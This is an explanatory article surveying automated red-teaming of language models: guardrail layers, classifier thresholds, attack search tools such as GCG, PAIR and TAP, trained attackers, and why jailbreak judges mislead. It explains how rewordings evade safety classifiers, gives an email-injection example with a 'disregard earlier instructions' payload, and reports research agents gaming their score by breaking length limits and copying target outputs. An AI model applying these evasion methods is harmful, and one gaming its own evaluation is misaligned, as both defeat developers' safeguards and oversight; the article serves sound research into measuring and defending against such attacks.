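# Automated generation of adversarial prompts for red-teaming language models, and why small rewordings get past guardrails

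## What red teams test and how a guardrail decides

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its makers can fix or measure the failures. Computer security borrowed the term from warfare, according to *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in and produces text, so most attacks on it are also text. The tester writes a prompt, reads the answer and checks whether the model did something its developer meant to prevent. OpenAI's developer guide *Red teaming* distinguishes this from ordinary evaluation, which measures whether a system behaves as intended. Red teaming examines how the system responds to adversarial, abusive or unexpected input.

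A red team tries to get past a model's guardrails, the safeguards that stop it from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions. Developers can train guardrails into the model or place them around it. In automated red teaming, programs write the hostile prompts, often thousands of them, and other programs judge the answers. Testers using this method repeatedly find that a model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another.

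### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually an outsider, who places hostile instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends that person a message containing a hidden instruction to disregard earlier instructions and show a malicious link, which the person may then click. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish instructions from material they are only supposed to process.

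That is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct one, the user types the hostile instruction, for instance to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules, and so attacks whoever runs the application. Specialists disagree about where direct injection ends and jailbreaking begins. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard taxonomy of attacks which, according to Swaney (2024), defines direct injection as a user's prompt that causes "unintended or unauthorized actions". That definition is broad enough to include jailbreaks, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note named after the NIST report. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose intentions the attack defeats: the developer's in a jailbreak, the user's in a prompt injection. This distinction is more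 useful for testers because the harms differ too. Jailbreaks mostly concern content dangerous to the public, while injections hurt a particular user through leaked data, deleted files or emails the user never authorised.

### The layers of a guardrail

A deployed assistant usually has several safeguards, which act at different points between question and answer.

The innermost guardrail is refusal learned in training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the worse one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The language model acquires a tendency to refuse rather than an explicit rule, so the developer has to test which requests trigger it.

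Developers also give the trained model instructions in text that precedes or surrounds each conversation. These instructions cost little and take minutes to change. Among the more elaborate ones Nasr and colleagues tested, Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material so that the model does not lose track of it.

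The outermost layer consists of safety classifiers, separate models that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or blocked. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user gets it. If either flags the text, the user receives a stock refusal. Developers like these classifiers because they require no change to the main model.

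*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of such safeguards. People attacked models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Models given example conversations showing good behaviour were not significantly harder to attack than plain models. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as their size increased. At every size, the hardest system to attack was one that drafted sixteen replies, ranked them for harm with a separate model and showed only the two least harmful. It resisted attacks largely by giving evasive replies. These models are long obsolete and the ranking may not hold today, but every filter faces the same trade-off between preventing harm and giving useful answers.

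### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A classifier typically gives a text a score, and the system blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the developer. For example, suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not give away the endings of crime novels. Its filter adds 4 points for "ending", 3 for "killer" and 3 for "last chapter". The chatbot receives six messages.

| Message | Should the filter block it? | Score |
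|---|---|---|
| Tell me the ending: who is the killer? | Yes | 7 |
| Name the killer. | Yes | 3 |
| Whom do the police arrest on the final page? | Yes | 0 |
| How long is the last chapter? | No | 3 |
| Do you stock a book on killer whales? | No | 3 |
| Which edition has larger print? | No | 0 |

With the threshold at 5, the filter blocks only the top message. It blocks no honest customers but misses two requests for spoilers. At 3, it misses only one, but it also blocks the customer with little time to read and the one who likes whales. To catch the question about the arrest, the shop would have to set the threshold at 0, which would block everybody.

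For a threshold t, the miss rate is the share of forbidden messages that score below t, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted messages that score t or more. Lowering t blocks every message, forbidden or permitted, that scores between the new value and the old one. Misses can therefore only fall or stay level, and false alarms can only rise or stay level. If a service receives a million messages a day and one in a thousand is forbidden, it receives 1,000 forbidden messages, and a false-alarm rate of 2% blocks nearly 20,000 permitted ones.

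A better score can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran several classifiers on the same 1,040 model responses, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 and flagged 20 other responses. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used test set, missed 21 and flagged 6 others. OpenAI's moderation tool did worse than both, missing 35 and flagging 45 others, partly because it has no category for misinformation; 23 of its misses were responses to requests for misinformation. The team also tested the effect of changing only the threshold. When a model graded the responses from 1 to 5, 4.6% counted as harmful with a threshold of 3, and 1.3% with a threshold of 5. The threshold made little difference for another grader, which used a scale from 0 to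 10, because most of its grades were at one end or the other.

The question about the arrest is a simple example of the rewording problem. It asks for the same secret as "Name the killer" but scores zero, so no usable threshold will catch it. Real classifiers are harder to fool because they learn from many examples and do not simply count words, but they still have to separate hostile text from innocent text that resembles it. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections read like routine office notices, which the detectors they tested could not flag without a marked rise in false alarms.

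### What the attacker can see

How easily an attacker finds such a wording depends partly on how much access they have to the system. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access to scores cannot see the weights but receives the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or labels. An attacker with the least access receives only the final answer.

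In the bookshop, with the threshold at 3, an attacker who shortens "Tell me the ending: who is the killer?" to "Name the killer" lowers the filter's score from 7 to 3 but is still blocked. Because both attempts are refused, the attacker can tell that the rewording helped only if the scores are visible.

White-box methods can use far more detail about the model, but they can require many queries. GCG, a well-known algorithm that uses gradients to find a string of characters to append to a request, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Bullwinkel and colleagues report that most commercial systems do not give outsiders the access that gradient methods need, and that simple hand-written techniques often work as well or better. Researchers who want to know how strong a defence is still tend to assume a well-informed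 attacker with plenty of computing power, as computer security has long done. Otherwise, a defence may do well only because the attacker had limited resources.

### The search loop and its success rates

Most automated tools involve three parties. The attacker is the model or program that writes the test prompts, the target is the system under test, and the judge is the model or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Nasr and colleagues describe the common structure of successful attacks as a loop of four steps:

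1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by what the target does with it.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the attacker, or its pool of candidates, and go round again.

An attacker who can see the bookshop filter's scores might try several shorter versions of the question, keep "Name the killer" because it scores lowest, and try synonyms in the next round until reaching the question about the arrest. The attack succeeds only if the question gets past the filter, the chatbot answers it, and the judge finds that the answer gives away the culprit.

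Methods differ mainly in how they propose prompts and adjust to the results. Gradient methods calculate which tokens to swap. Search methods keep a population of prompts and mutate the best ones, often using a language model to suggest the mutations. Reinforcement learning updates the attacking model to make it more likely to write the sort of prompt that earned a reward. A human tester who reads a refusal and tries a different approach follows the same loop, more slowly but sometimes with better ideas.

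Red teams usually summarize a test with the attack success rate (ASR), which appears in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. ASR can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that the attacker reaches, and the two can differ widely. ASR@N is the share of goals reached at least once within N attempts. Suppose an attacker makes four attempts at each of five goals. One goal is reached every time, a second only on the third attempt, a third only on the fourth, and the other two never. Six of the twenty attempts succeed, so the ASR per attempt is 30%. ASR@1 is 20%, because only one of the five goals is reached on the first attempt, and ASR@4 is 60%, because three are reached within four attempts.

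Errors by the judge also affect every such figure. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a small test of a deliberately weak office chatbot that relied on the language model alone to enforce users' permissions. The automatic grader reported that the chatbot had passed 93.3% of the tests. A manual check found that the grader had missed one of the two failures, which lowered the pass rate to 86.7%.

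### From crowdworkers to open tools

Ganguli and colleagues used 324 crowdworkers as their red team, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but about 80% came from roughly 50 people, so the data mostly reflect what those people thought to try.

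Hiring more people was not enough to keep up with the number of products. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft had tested more than 100 by October 2024, and they report that the volume and the widening range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical. Automation also helps because the same prompt can fail several times and then succeed, as NVISO points out, so a tester has to repeat it to learn how often it works. People are still needed, among other things to judge answers in medicine or cybersecurity, where Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges less reliable.

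Three open-source tools are in common use, and their vocabularies map onto much the same parts.

| Job | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply hostile requests | Probes | Datasets | Plugins |
| Vary or deliver them | Buffs | Converters, attacks | Strategies |
| Connect to the tested system | Generators | Targets | Targets |
| Judge the answers | Detectors | Scorers | Graders |

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is the closest to a ready-made test. It has more than 190 probes, each looking for a particular weakness, and by default collects five answers to every prompt. Many of the original version's probes used a fixed list, which Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged covers a limited range of possible inputs. The original probes also included a trainable attacker that responds to the target's answers. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is more of a toolkit for building tests,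 with a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python library. Its converters can translate a prompt, rephrase it in a hundred ways or overlay it as text on an image, and testers can combine them.

Promptfoo combines a type of weakness with a method of delivering the attack. It can feed earlier failures into new attempts until it finds a flaw or reaches a set limit (Promptfoo, *Architecture*), so its result is a kind of ASR@N. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the company and would keep developing the open-source project. Newer systems also automate the set-up. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an agent that assembles and runs attacks from a tester's plain-language description of the objective.

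A clean report from any of these tools does not show how many failures the tool missed, and researchers have tried several ways to address that gap. Benchmarks that give different attack programs the same goals can rank the programs, at least for the targets and judges used. Experiments that reword a request without changing what it asks for can show that the wording made the difference, and researchers can look for the mechanism by taking measurements inside the model. Statistics on repeated attempts can estimate what more attempts would achieve, as long as the attacker keeps drawing prompts from the same source. Proofs can establish what a whole class of filters cannot do, under assumptions that a given product may not meet. An attack designed for a particular defence can show that the defence fails, but an unsuccessful attack does not show that it is sound. Bug bounties and live traffic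 bring in people with ideas and motives that no benchmark designer had, but often without a reliable count of failed attempts.

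## Benchmarks of tools that search for prompts

One way to automate an attack is to search for a prompt that works, leaving the attacking model unchanged. Training the attacker is a separate approach with its own benchmarks. The best-known search tools date from 2023, and the models they first broke are obsolete. But newer tools reuse their parts and papers still quote their success rates, so it helps to know what each 2023 tool was designed to maximise and how many queries it used.

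### The tools of 2023

GCG, the gradient method that appends a string of tokens to a request, is short for greedy coordinate gradient. Harm is hard to express as a number that a program can push up or down, so Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, chose a simpler objective: the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. A model that has begun to comply usually carries on. If x is the whole input and y the chosen opening, GCG tries to minimise

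L(x) = −log p(y | x),

which is zero when the model is certain to open that way and rises as the opening becomes less likely.

Tokens are discrete, so GCG cannot improve the string through gradual changes. At each step it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens at every position would lower the loss L most. It then draws a random batch of these single-token swaps, computes the true loss for each and keeps the best. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance and tried swaps only there. AutoPrompt made Vicuna, an open model, reproduce a chosen string in 25% of trials, while GCG did so in 88%.

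To find one string that works for many requests, GCG adds up the losses over several requests and several models. Strings tuned on small open models also worked on commercial models, up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were easier because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The method needs many queries, 256,000 per goal in a standard run, and the attacker must have the weights of at least one model.

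*GPTFUZZER* (2023) describes a tool that doesn't need access to the target model's weights. Its design is borrowed from AFL, a program that tests software by feeding it mutated inputs to see which ones break it. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written jailbreak templates, alters them and tries the results on the target. Because it doesn't use gradients, its only feedback is which templates get harmful answers, and the resources it uses depend on how many mutations the tester is willing to try.

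PAIR replaced random mutation with a second language model that uses each refusal to generate a new prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the objective as finding a prompt P for which JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's reply. The attacker model receives each reply along with the judge's score, while the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, which limits it to 90 queries per goal.

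The PAIR paper reports an average of 10 queries per success on Vicuna and 56 on Llama-2, but those averages leave out failed attempts. With failures included, PAIR needed about 2,200 queries per success on Llama-2, because it reached only 4 of 100 goals and used the full 90 queries on each of the other 96. On Vicuna, where it reached 88 goals, the figure is about 22, a tiny fraction of what GCG needs.

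TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), turned PAIR's revisions into a branching search that drops unpromising branches early. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *REPRO* that TAP had a success rate above 80% on GPT-4, but that both TAP and PAIR did far worse on models with stronger safety training, such as Llama-2 and Claude.

Testers now use these programs mainly as baselines and as components of other tools. *OpenRT* (2026) runs GCG, GPTFuzzer and PAIR in one framework, with a judge that the tester can replace. REPRO, a replacement built by Alotaibi and Ahmed, evolves a population of prompts. A language model merges techniques from several parent prompts, and the program favours whichever of 14 families of strategy has worked so far. Other replacements search over choices of ingredients or whole attack programs instead of individual prompts.

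### Ordinary prompt optimisers

Many software developers now use an optimiser instead of tuning their prompts by hand. They give it some examples and a score, and it rewrites the prompt until the score stops rising. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three optimisers from DSPy, a popular programming framework, and changed the score to reward dangerous answers instead of correct ones.

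The optimisers edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and left the harmful questions unchanged. The 150 questions came from two public safety datasets. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each answer from 0 to 1, and the optimisers tried to raise the average rating. The baseline was a bare instruction to answer the question.

| Target | Baseline | After MIPROv2 | After GEPA | After SIMBA |
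|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Qwen's average danger score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 without special attack software, and that rise is too large to dismiss. Because the score is an average and not a success rate, 0.79 could mean that most answers were extremely dangerous or that nearly all were fairly dangerous. The same judge scored answers during the search and in the final test, and the only check on it was the team's own reading of 25 answers. The paper describes no separate set of questions for the final test, so some of the gain may be specific to the 150 questions used. The paper ranks GEPA second among the optimisers, but MIPROv2 came second on Llama and Qwen.

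The threat is also narrower than the title suggests, because the attacker must be able to edit the system prompt. A business building on the model or anyone running an open model can do this, but a person chatting with a company's assistant normally cannot.

### Learning which ingredients to combine

WildTeaming, an earlier project, collected about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. It combined them at random and had a language model write an attack from each combination. Even with only two tactics per request, there are more than 8 trillion possible combinations, and random sampling doesn't use past successes to choose which to try next.

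*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a small neural network that learns which combinations to try. The network is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward each choice brings. In every round it scores 500 random combinations. For each one it predicts an average reward μ and an uncertainty σ, then draws a score from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The combination with the highest score goes to the attacking model. A combination that the network has learned little about has a wide spread and so sometimes gets the highest score, which keeps the search from settling too early. After the target replies, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judges whether the attack worked, and the network updates its predictions. The program blocks combinations that have already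 succeeded, so the network has to generalise to others.

The single-tactic version of the network has only about 2,200 weights. Over 10,000 attempts, it raised the share of successful attempts from WildTeaming's 8.8% to 45.0% on Llama-3-70B, and from 25.2% to 56.7% on Mistral-7B. Those figures come from a setting that favours known successes. A setting that explores more reached 15.5% on Llama-3-70B, with attacks about as varied as random ones. A network trained on Mistral reached 25.4% on Llama-3-70B without further training, so part of what it learned was not specific to Mistral. Each simulation against WildTeaming took between 70 and 120 GPU-hours.

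WildTeaming is a fair baseline here because it had the same attacker, judge and number of attempts. The system's better-known result, on the 400 goals in HarmBench, is less informative. It scored 100% against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, while the best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 97.6% and 67.2%. But according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the system had up to 150 attempts at each goal after 10,000 rounds of training, and the rivals' scores came from an earlier publication. An attacker with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed on 95% of goals in 150 attempts.

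### Agents that rewrite the attack

AutoRISE gives the search to a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run programs. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, let Claude Code rewrite a single file containing the whole attack procedure: which techniques it uses, how it combines them and which target gets which. Another program, which the agent cannot edit, runs the file for five minutes and computes

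S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered).

The agent also sees which attacks failed and what reasons the judges gave. If S rises, the agent keeps the new version. Otherwise, it goes back to the old one and tries another idea.

The team ran the agent against GPT-4.1 with three levels of permission to test whether the freedom to write code mattered. In the last cycles of the run, its success rate averaged 46% when it could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% with no restrictions. The best single cycles of the two freer versions were close, at 83% and 85%, so the unrestricted agent's advantage came mostly from finding new attacks after the old ones became less effective.

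The team then ran two longer searches, one against four mid-range models and the other against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, at a total cost of $116. It kept 200 successful prompts from each search and tested them on 11 models alongside eight earlier collections of prompts. GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 voted on every answer. On the five models that neither search had attacked, the prompts from the search against mid-range models succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for JBDistill-Bench, the best earlier collection. This is the 17-point lead reported in the paper's abstract.

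Most of that lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, where the new prompts scored 88% against 37%. GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which the agent had attacked during the search. Without it, the lead shrinks to 8.5 points (28.0% against 19.5%). On Grok 4, an older collection called WildJailbreak did better than the new prompts, 28.6% to 21.0%. The paper's other headline gain, up to 16 points on frontier models, was on o4-mini, one of the two models that the second search was tuned against. On GPT-5.2, a cleaner test, the second set scored 8.5%, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier collection.

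The comparison also provides little evidence of how well AutoRISE searches for prompts. Its 200 prompts were selected because they had succeeded, while the team sent the earlier collections to every model unchanged. Some of those collections, including HarmBench, are lists of harmful requests that an attack tool is supposed to disguise first, so refusing them undisguised is easy for a modern model.

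In *Claudini* (2026), agents invent new versions of GCG. The agents start with 33 published methods and their results. They write a new optimiser, run it within a fixed computing budget, study the outcome, and repeat the process about 100 times. The optimisers still minimise the same loss as GCG, so they need the target model's weights.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best new method got the model to classify 80% of these as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The published methods had nearly perfect losses on the training request but much worse losses on the others, which suggests that they had overfitted. Even if a message gets past this filter, the model behind it could still refuse the request.

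The second test is more impressive. The agents developed optimisers by trying to make three small models output random strings of tokens. These optimisers were then tested on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, which none of the agents had seen. The best optimiser hijacked it on all 50 test instructions, while the strongest earlier method reached 82%, even with automatically tuned settings. An attack succeeded if the model output one fixed word, so scoring required no judgement.

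The agents mostly recombined published ideas. When one started with GCG alone instead of the full library, its best loss was 2.12 rather than 0.12. They also cheated. In one run against the filter, the agent began, after about 95 versions, to lengthen the string beyond the permitted limit and search for lucky random seeds. Its training score improved dramatically but its results on the held-out requests did not, which showed the researchers that the progress was false. Another agent found that it could copy the desired output into its starting string, and the researchers had to forbid it.

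### Why the success rates do not compare

GCG's results show that a success rate means little outside its own experiment. Zou and colleagues report 99 successes out of 100 on Vicuna, but Chao and colleagues got 56% when they ran GCG on a version of Vicuna with different goals and a different judge. "PAIR's success rate" is also ambiguous because PAIR has been used with two judges. The paper's main results rely on Llama Guard, but according to *TRAP* (2026), the judge released with PAIR is GPT-4 with a rating scale, on which only the top rating counts as a success.

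The 2026 papers differ in almost everything that affects the result.

| Work | What the headline figure measures | Judge | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamsi and colleagues | Average danger score | GPT-5.1, which also steered the search | Same questions, plain system prompt |
| Zymet and colleagues | Goals reached within 150 attempts | HarmBench's classifier | Figures from an earlier paper |
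| Gautam and colleagues | Share of 200 selected prompts that work | Majority of three models | Other prompt collections, unchanged |
| *Claudini* | Share of cases with one exact output | None needed | 33 methods, rerun |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Goals reached before the search gave up | The judge that steered the search | Figures from the original papers |

REPRO's success rate is 100% on all 36 of its targets, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 24 queries per goal. Alotaibi and Ahmed are unusually open about the fact that the search stops as soon as its judge accepts an answer, and that the same verdict counts as the success. The rate therefore shows that the search always satisfied its own judge within the limit. They decline to rank REPRO against other tools, which is the right decision for most papers in this area.

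A useful ranking would need the same goals, the same version of each target, the same number of attempts and the same judge. A framework like OpenRT makes that practical, but a shared judge can still make errors, possibly more often for one attack than another.

### How judges mislead

A judge can record a success even when the attack failed. Suppose someone asks the bookshop's chatbot for the killer's name, and it replies, "What a marvellous novel! I'd hate to spoil it." A judge that checks for an apology may count this as a success because the reply doesn't contain one. If the chatbot confidently names the wrong character instead, a judge that checks for a confident answer will also record a success.

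Researchers recognised both errors early, and introduced HarmBench and StrongREJECT in 2024 to standardise scoring. HarmBench supplied a common set of harmful goals and a classifier trained to judge the answers. StrongREJECT supplied an automatic grader. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recounts that StrongREJECT also showed many celebrated jailbreaks were "empty", meaning the model stopped refusing but said little of use.

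StrongREJECT's scoring rules have since proved too generous also. Gautam and colleagues had their three judges apply the rules to 1,100 answers that people had already labelled. Averaged over three datasets, precision was 66.5%, so about a third of the recorded successes were false, because the judges gave credit to answers that discussed the topic without helping anyone do harm. When the judges scored only whether an answer enabled harm, precision rose to 91.3%, while recall, the share of real successes they caught, fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight published scoring methods on one dataset and found one with a precision of 29%, because it tended to count any agreeable reply as a jailbreak.

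*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest of these audits, attacked four open models with five methods, including GCG and PAIR, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful. The human labelers agreed with the grader on 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement, but its grades match the counts.) The most common human grade was the lowest, for an explicit refusal. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of the same answers, were right only slightly more often than chance.

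That last result is easy to overstate because every answer in the set had already triggered one judge, so most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, were missing. Gao tested HarmBench's classifier on 596 answers without that filter and found it 90% accurate, though HarmBench had used the same set to validate it. The classifier is probably good at ordinary answers and poor at the strange or half-compliant ones that attacks produce, and comparisons between attacks depend on those.

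Small general-purpose models, which researchers often use as judges because they are cheap to run on one machine, tend to err in the other direction. Gao tried three and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 answers to eight judges, with the same instructions, and got success rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. Human readers of a sample from that set put the true rate at about 27%, higher than any of the judges did. The smaller judges repeatedly mistook harmful answers for evasions when the attack had framed them as fiction or history. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B found no successes, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the answers, because most were refusals and both judges recognised those. Reporting only the agreement rate would make this judge seem more reliable than it was.

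Searching for attacks makes false alarms a bigger problem, because the search continues until the judge marks a response as a success. If a chatbot refuses everything, and a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for successes with independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. PAIR, using its full allowance of 90 queries per goal, would therefore be credited with breaking this chatbot on about 60% of the goals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt, was the attack most exposed to this problem. On one target, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

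An attacker that receives the judge's score can also learn which answers the judge scores highly. One attack in the same audit, a version of GCG, uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks from their early steps to their late ones and found no steady rise in how harmful people found the answers. This does not prove that the attacks were exploiting the judge, but a method meant to produce more harmful answers as it runs should show such a rise. Judges are easy to mislead. Gao reversed the small judges' verdicts on 57% to 100% of the harmful answers they had caught, without removing any of the harmful content. HarmBench's classifier resisted those changes, but a search that used its weights reversed its verdict in 21 of 30 cases.

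Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. Dividing the result by recall puts the missed successes back:

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall.

For HarmBench's classifier, which has a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 on Gao's data, a reported success rate of 50% becomes 43% after correction. For the best of the small judges, it becomes 63%. The formula works for single attempts, and only if precision and recall come from human labels on the same attack and target, since both change with the kind of answer. For goals with many attempts, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers before counting a success, instead of stopping at the first. This requires more queries and would lower some of the field's most impressive figures.

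## Benchmarks of attackers trained to produce varied prompts

Other teams train the attacker, usually by reinforcement learning with the judge's scores as the reward. Once trained, the attacker can write prompts on request without a new search for each goal. But if it is rewarded only for success, it tends to find one kind of prompt that works and repeat it. Much of the research on trained attackers since 2022 has tried to prevent this problem, called mode collapse.

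### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) pioneered the use of language models to generate adversarial prompts, but its trained attacker produced little variety. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, and a smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Afterwards, more than 40% did, but 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so training led the attacker to repeat that question.

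Rewarding only success encourages this even when training works perfectly. Suppose an attacker knows three kinds of question, A, B and C, which get the bookshop's chatbot to give away an ending 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, respectively.

| Questions the attacker asks | Average reward | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.60 | 1 |
| A and B equally | 0.55 | 2 |
| A, B and C equally | 0.50 | 3 |

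The shop would learn most from the attacker in the bottom row, but training pushes the attacker towards the behavior in the top row. Even if all three questions worked equally well, variety would not increase the reward, and training would reinforce whichever question the attacker found first.

Perez and colleagues expected some of this and penalised the attacker for drifting from its starting point. Training minimised

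α × (drift from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss).

The 78% figure comes from α = 0.3, the weakest penalty tested. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those paid people had written for an earlier dataset. But a stronger penalty keeps the attacker closer to its starting model, which may be bad at red teaming.

Newer training methods have the same problem. One of the most popular is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker writes a group of prompts for one goal and each prompt earns credit for beating the group's average. If r is a prompt's reward, its credit is

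A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a small defender that was also learning. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the sentence embeddings of prompts written for the same goal. These embeddings represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. During training, that distance fell by 37% to 39% in all three runs, while the share of goals reached on the first attempt rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks in early rounds to 63% in late ones.

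The true loss of variety may be somewhat smaller than measured, because the attacker's prompts grew longer during training and long prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing interim results that already showed the narrowing, which could have exaggerated the final figures. In two of the runs, variety first rose to about 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level, so an early check would have missed the problem. The experiment did not isolate a cause. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looks for one by adding a run with a frozen defender and another with half the learning rate.

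### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the attacker for trying something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed this idea from research on agents that explore unfamiliar surroundings. Their attacker π writes a prompt x, receives an answer y, and learns to maximise the average of

R(y) − β × drift − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁ B₁(x) + λ₂ B₂(x).

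R(y) measures how toxic the answer is, and the drift term is the familiar penalty for leaving the starting model. The logarithm rewards the attacker for choosing prompts it considers unlikely, which keeps its choices random. Randomness alone isn't enough, because an attacker can choose at random from a handful of old prompts. B₁ and B₂ therefore compare each new prompt with all the earlier ones. B₁ falls as more of its word sequences match theirs. B₂ does the same for meaning:

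B₂(x) = − Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)),

where φ(x) is the prompt's embedding, the sum runs over every earlier prompt x′, and the cosine is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning.

In the bookshop example, suppose repetition has cut the reward for A by 0.15. A now earns 0.45, while B, which the attacker has hardly used, earns 0.50. The attacker switches to B until repetition lowers B's reward too.

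Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a very small model, as the attacker. In a task where the target continued film reviews, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied. When the targets were models that follow instructions, it also drew more toxic answers than the other methods, so exploring helped it find better attacks. Another method, which rewarded variety in the target's answers, did not make the prompts much more varied. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) had earlier removed the reward for variety from their own system in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, and the attacker then produced only a very narrow set of prompts. These targets were easy to attack by today's standards, but later systems still use the same novelty terms.

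Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, identify two weaknesses in the curiosity method. One is that the embedding bonus, which they describe as an average over all past prompts, stops responding as the history grows. After 10,000 prompts, repeating one of them changes its average similarity to the history by only about 0.0001. An attacker can therefore find one unusual prompt, far from all the others, and keep collecting the bonus for it. DiveR-CT compares each prompt with only its k nearest neighbours in the history:

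B(x) = −(1/k) Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over the k most similar x′.

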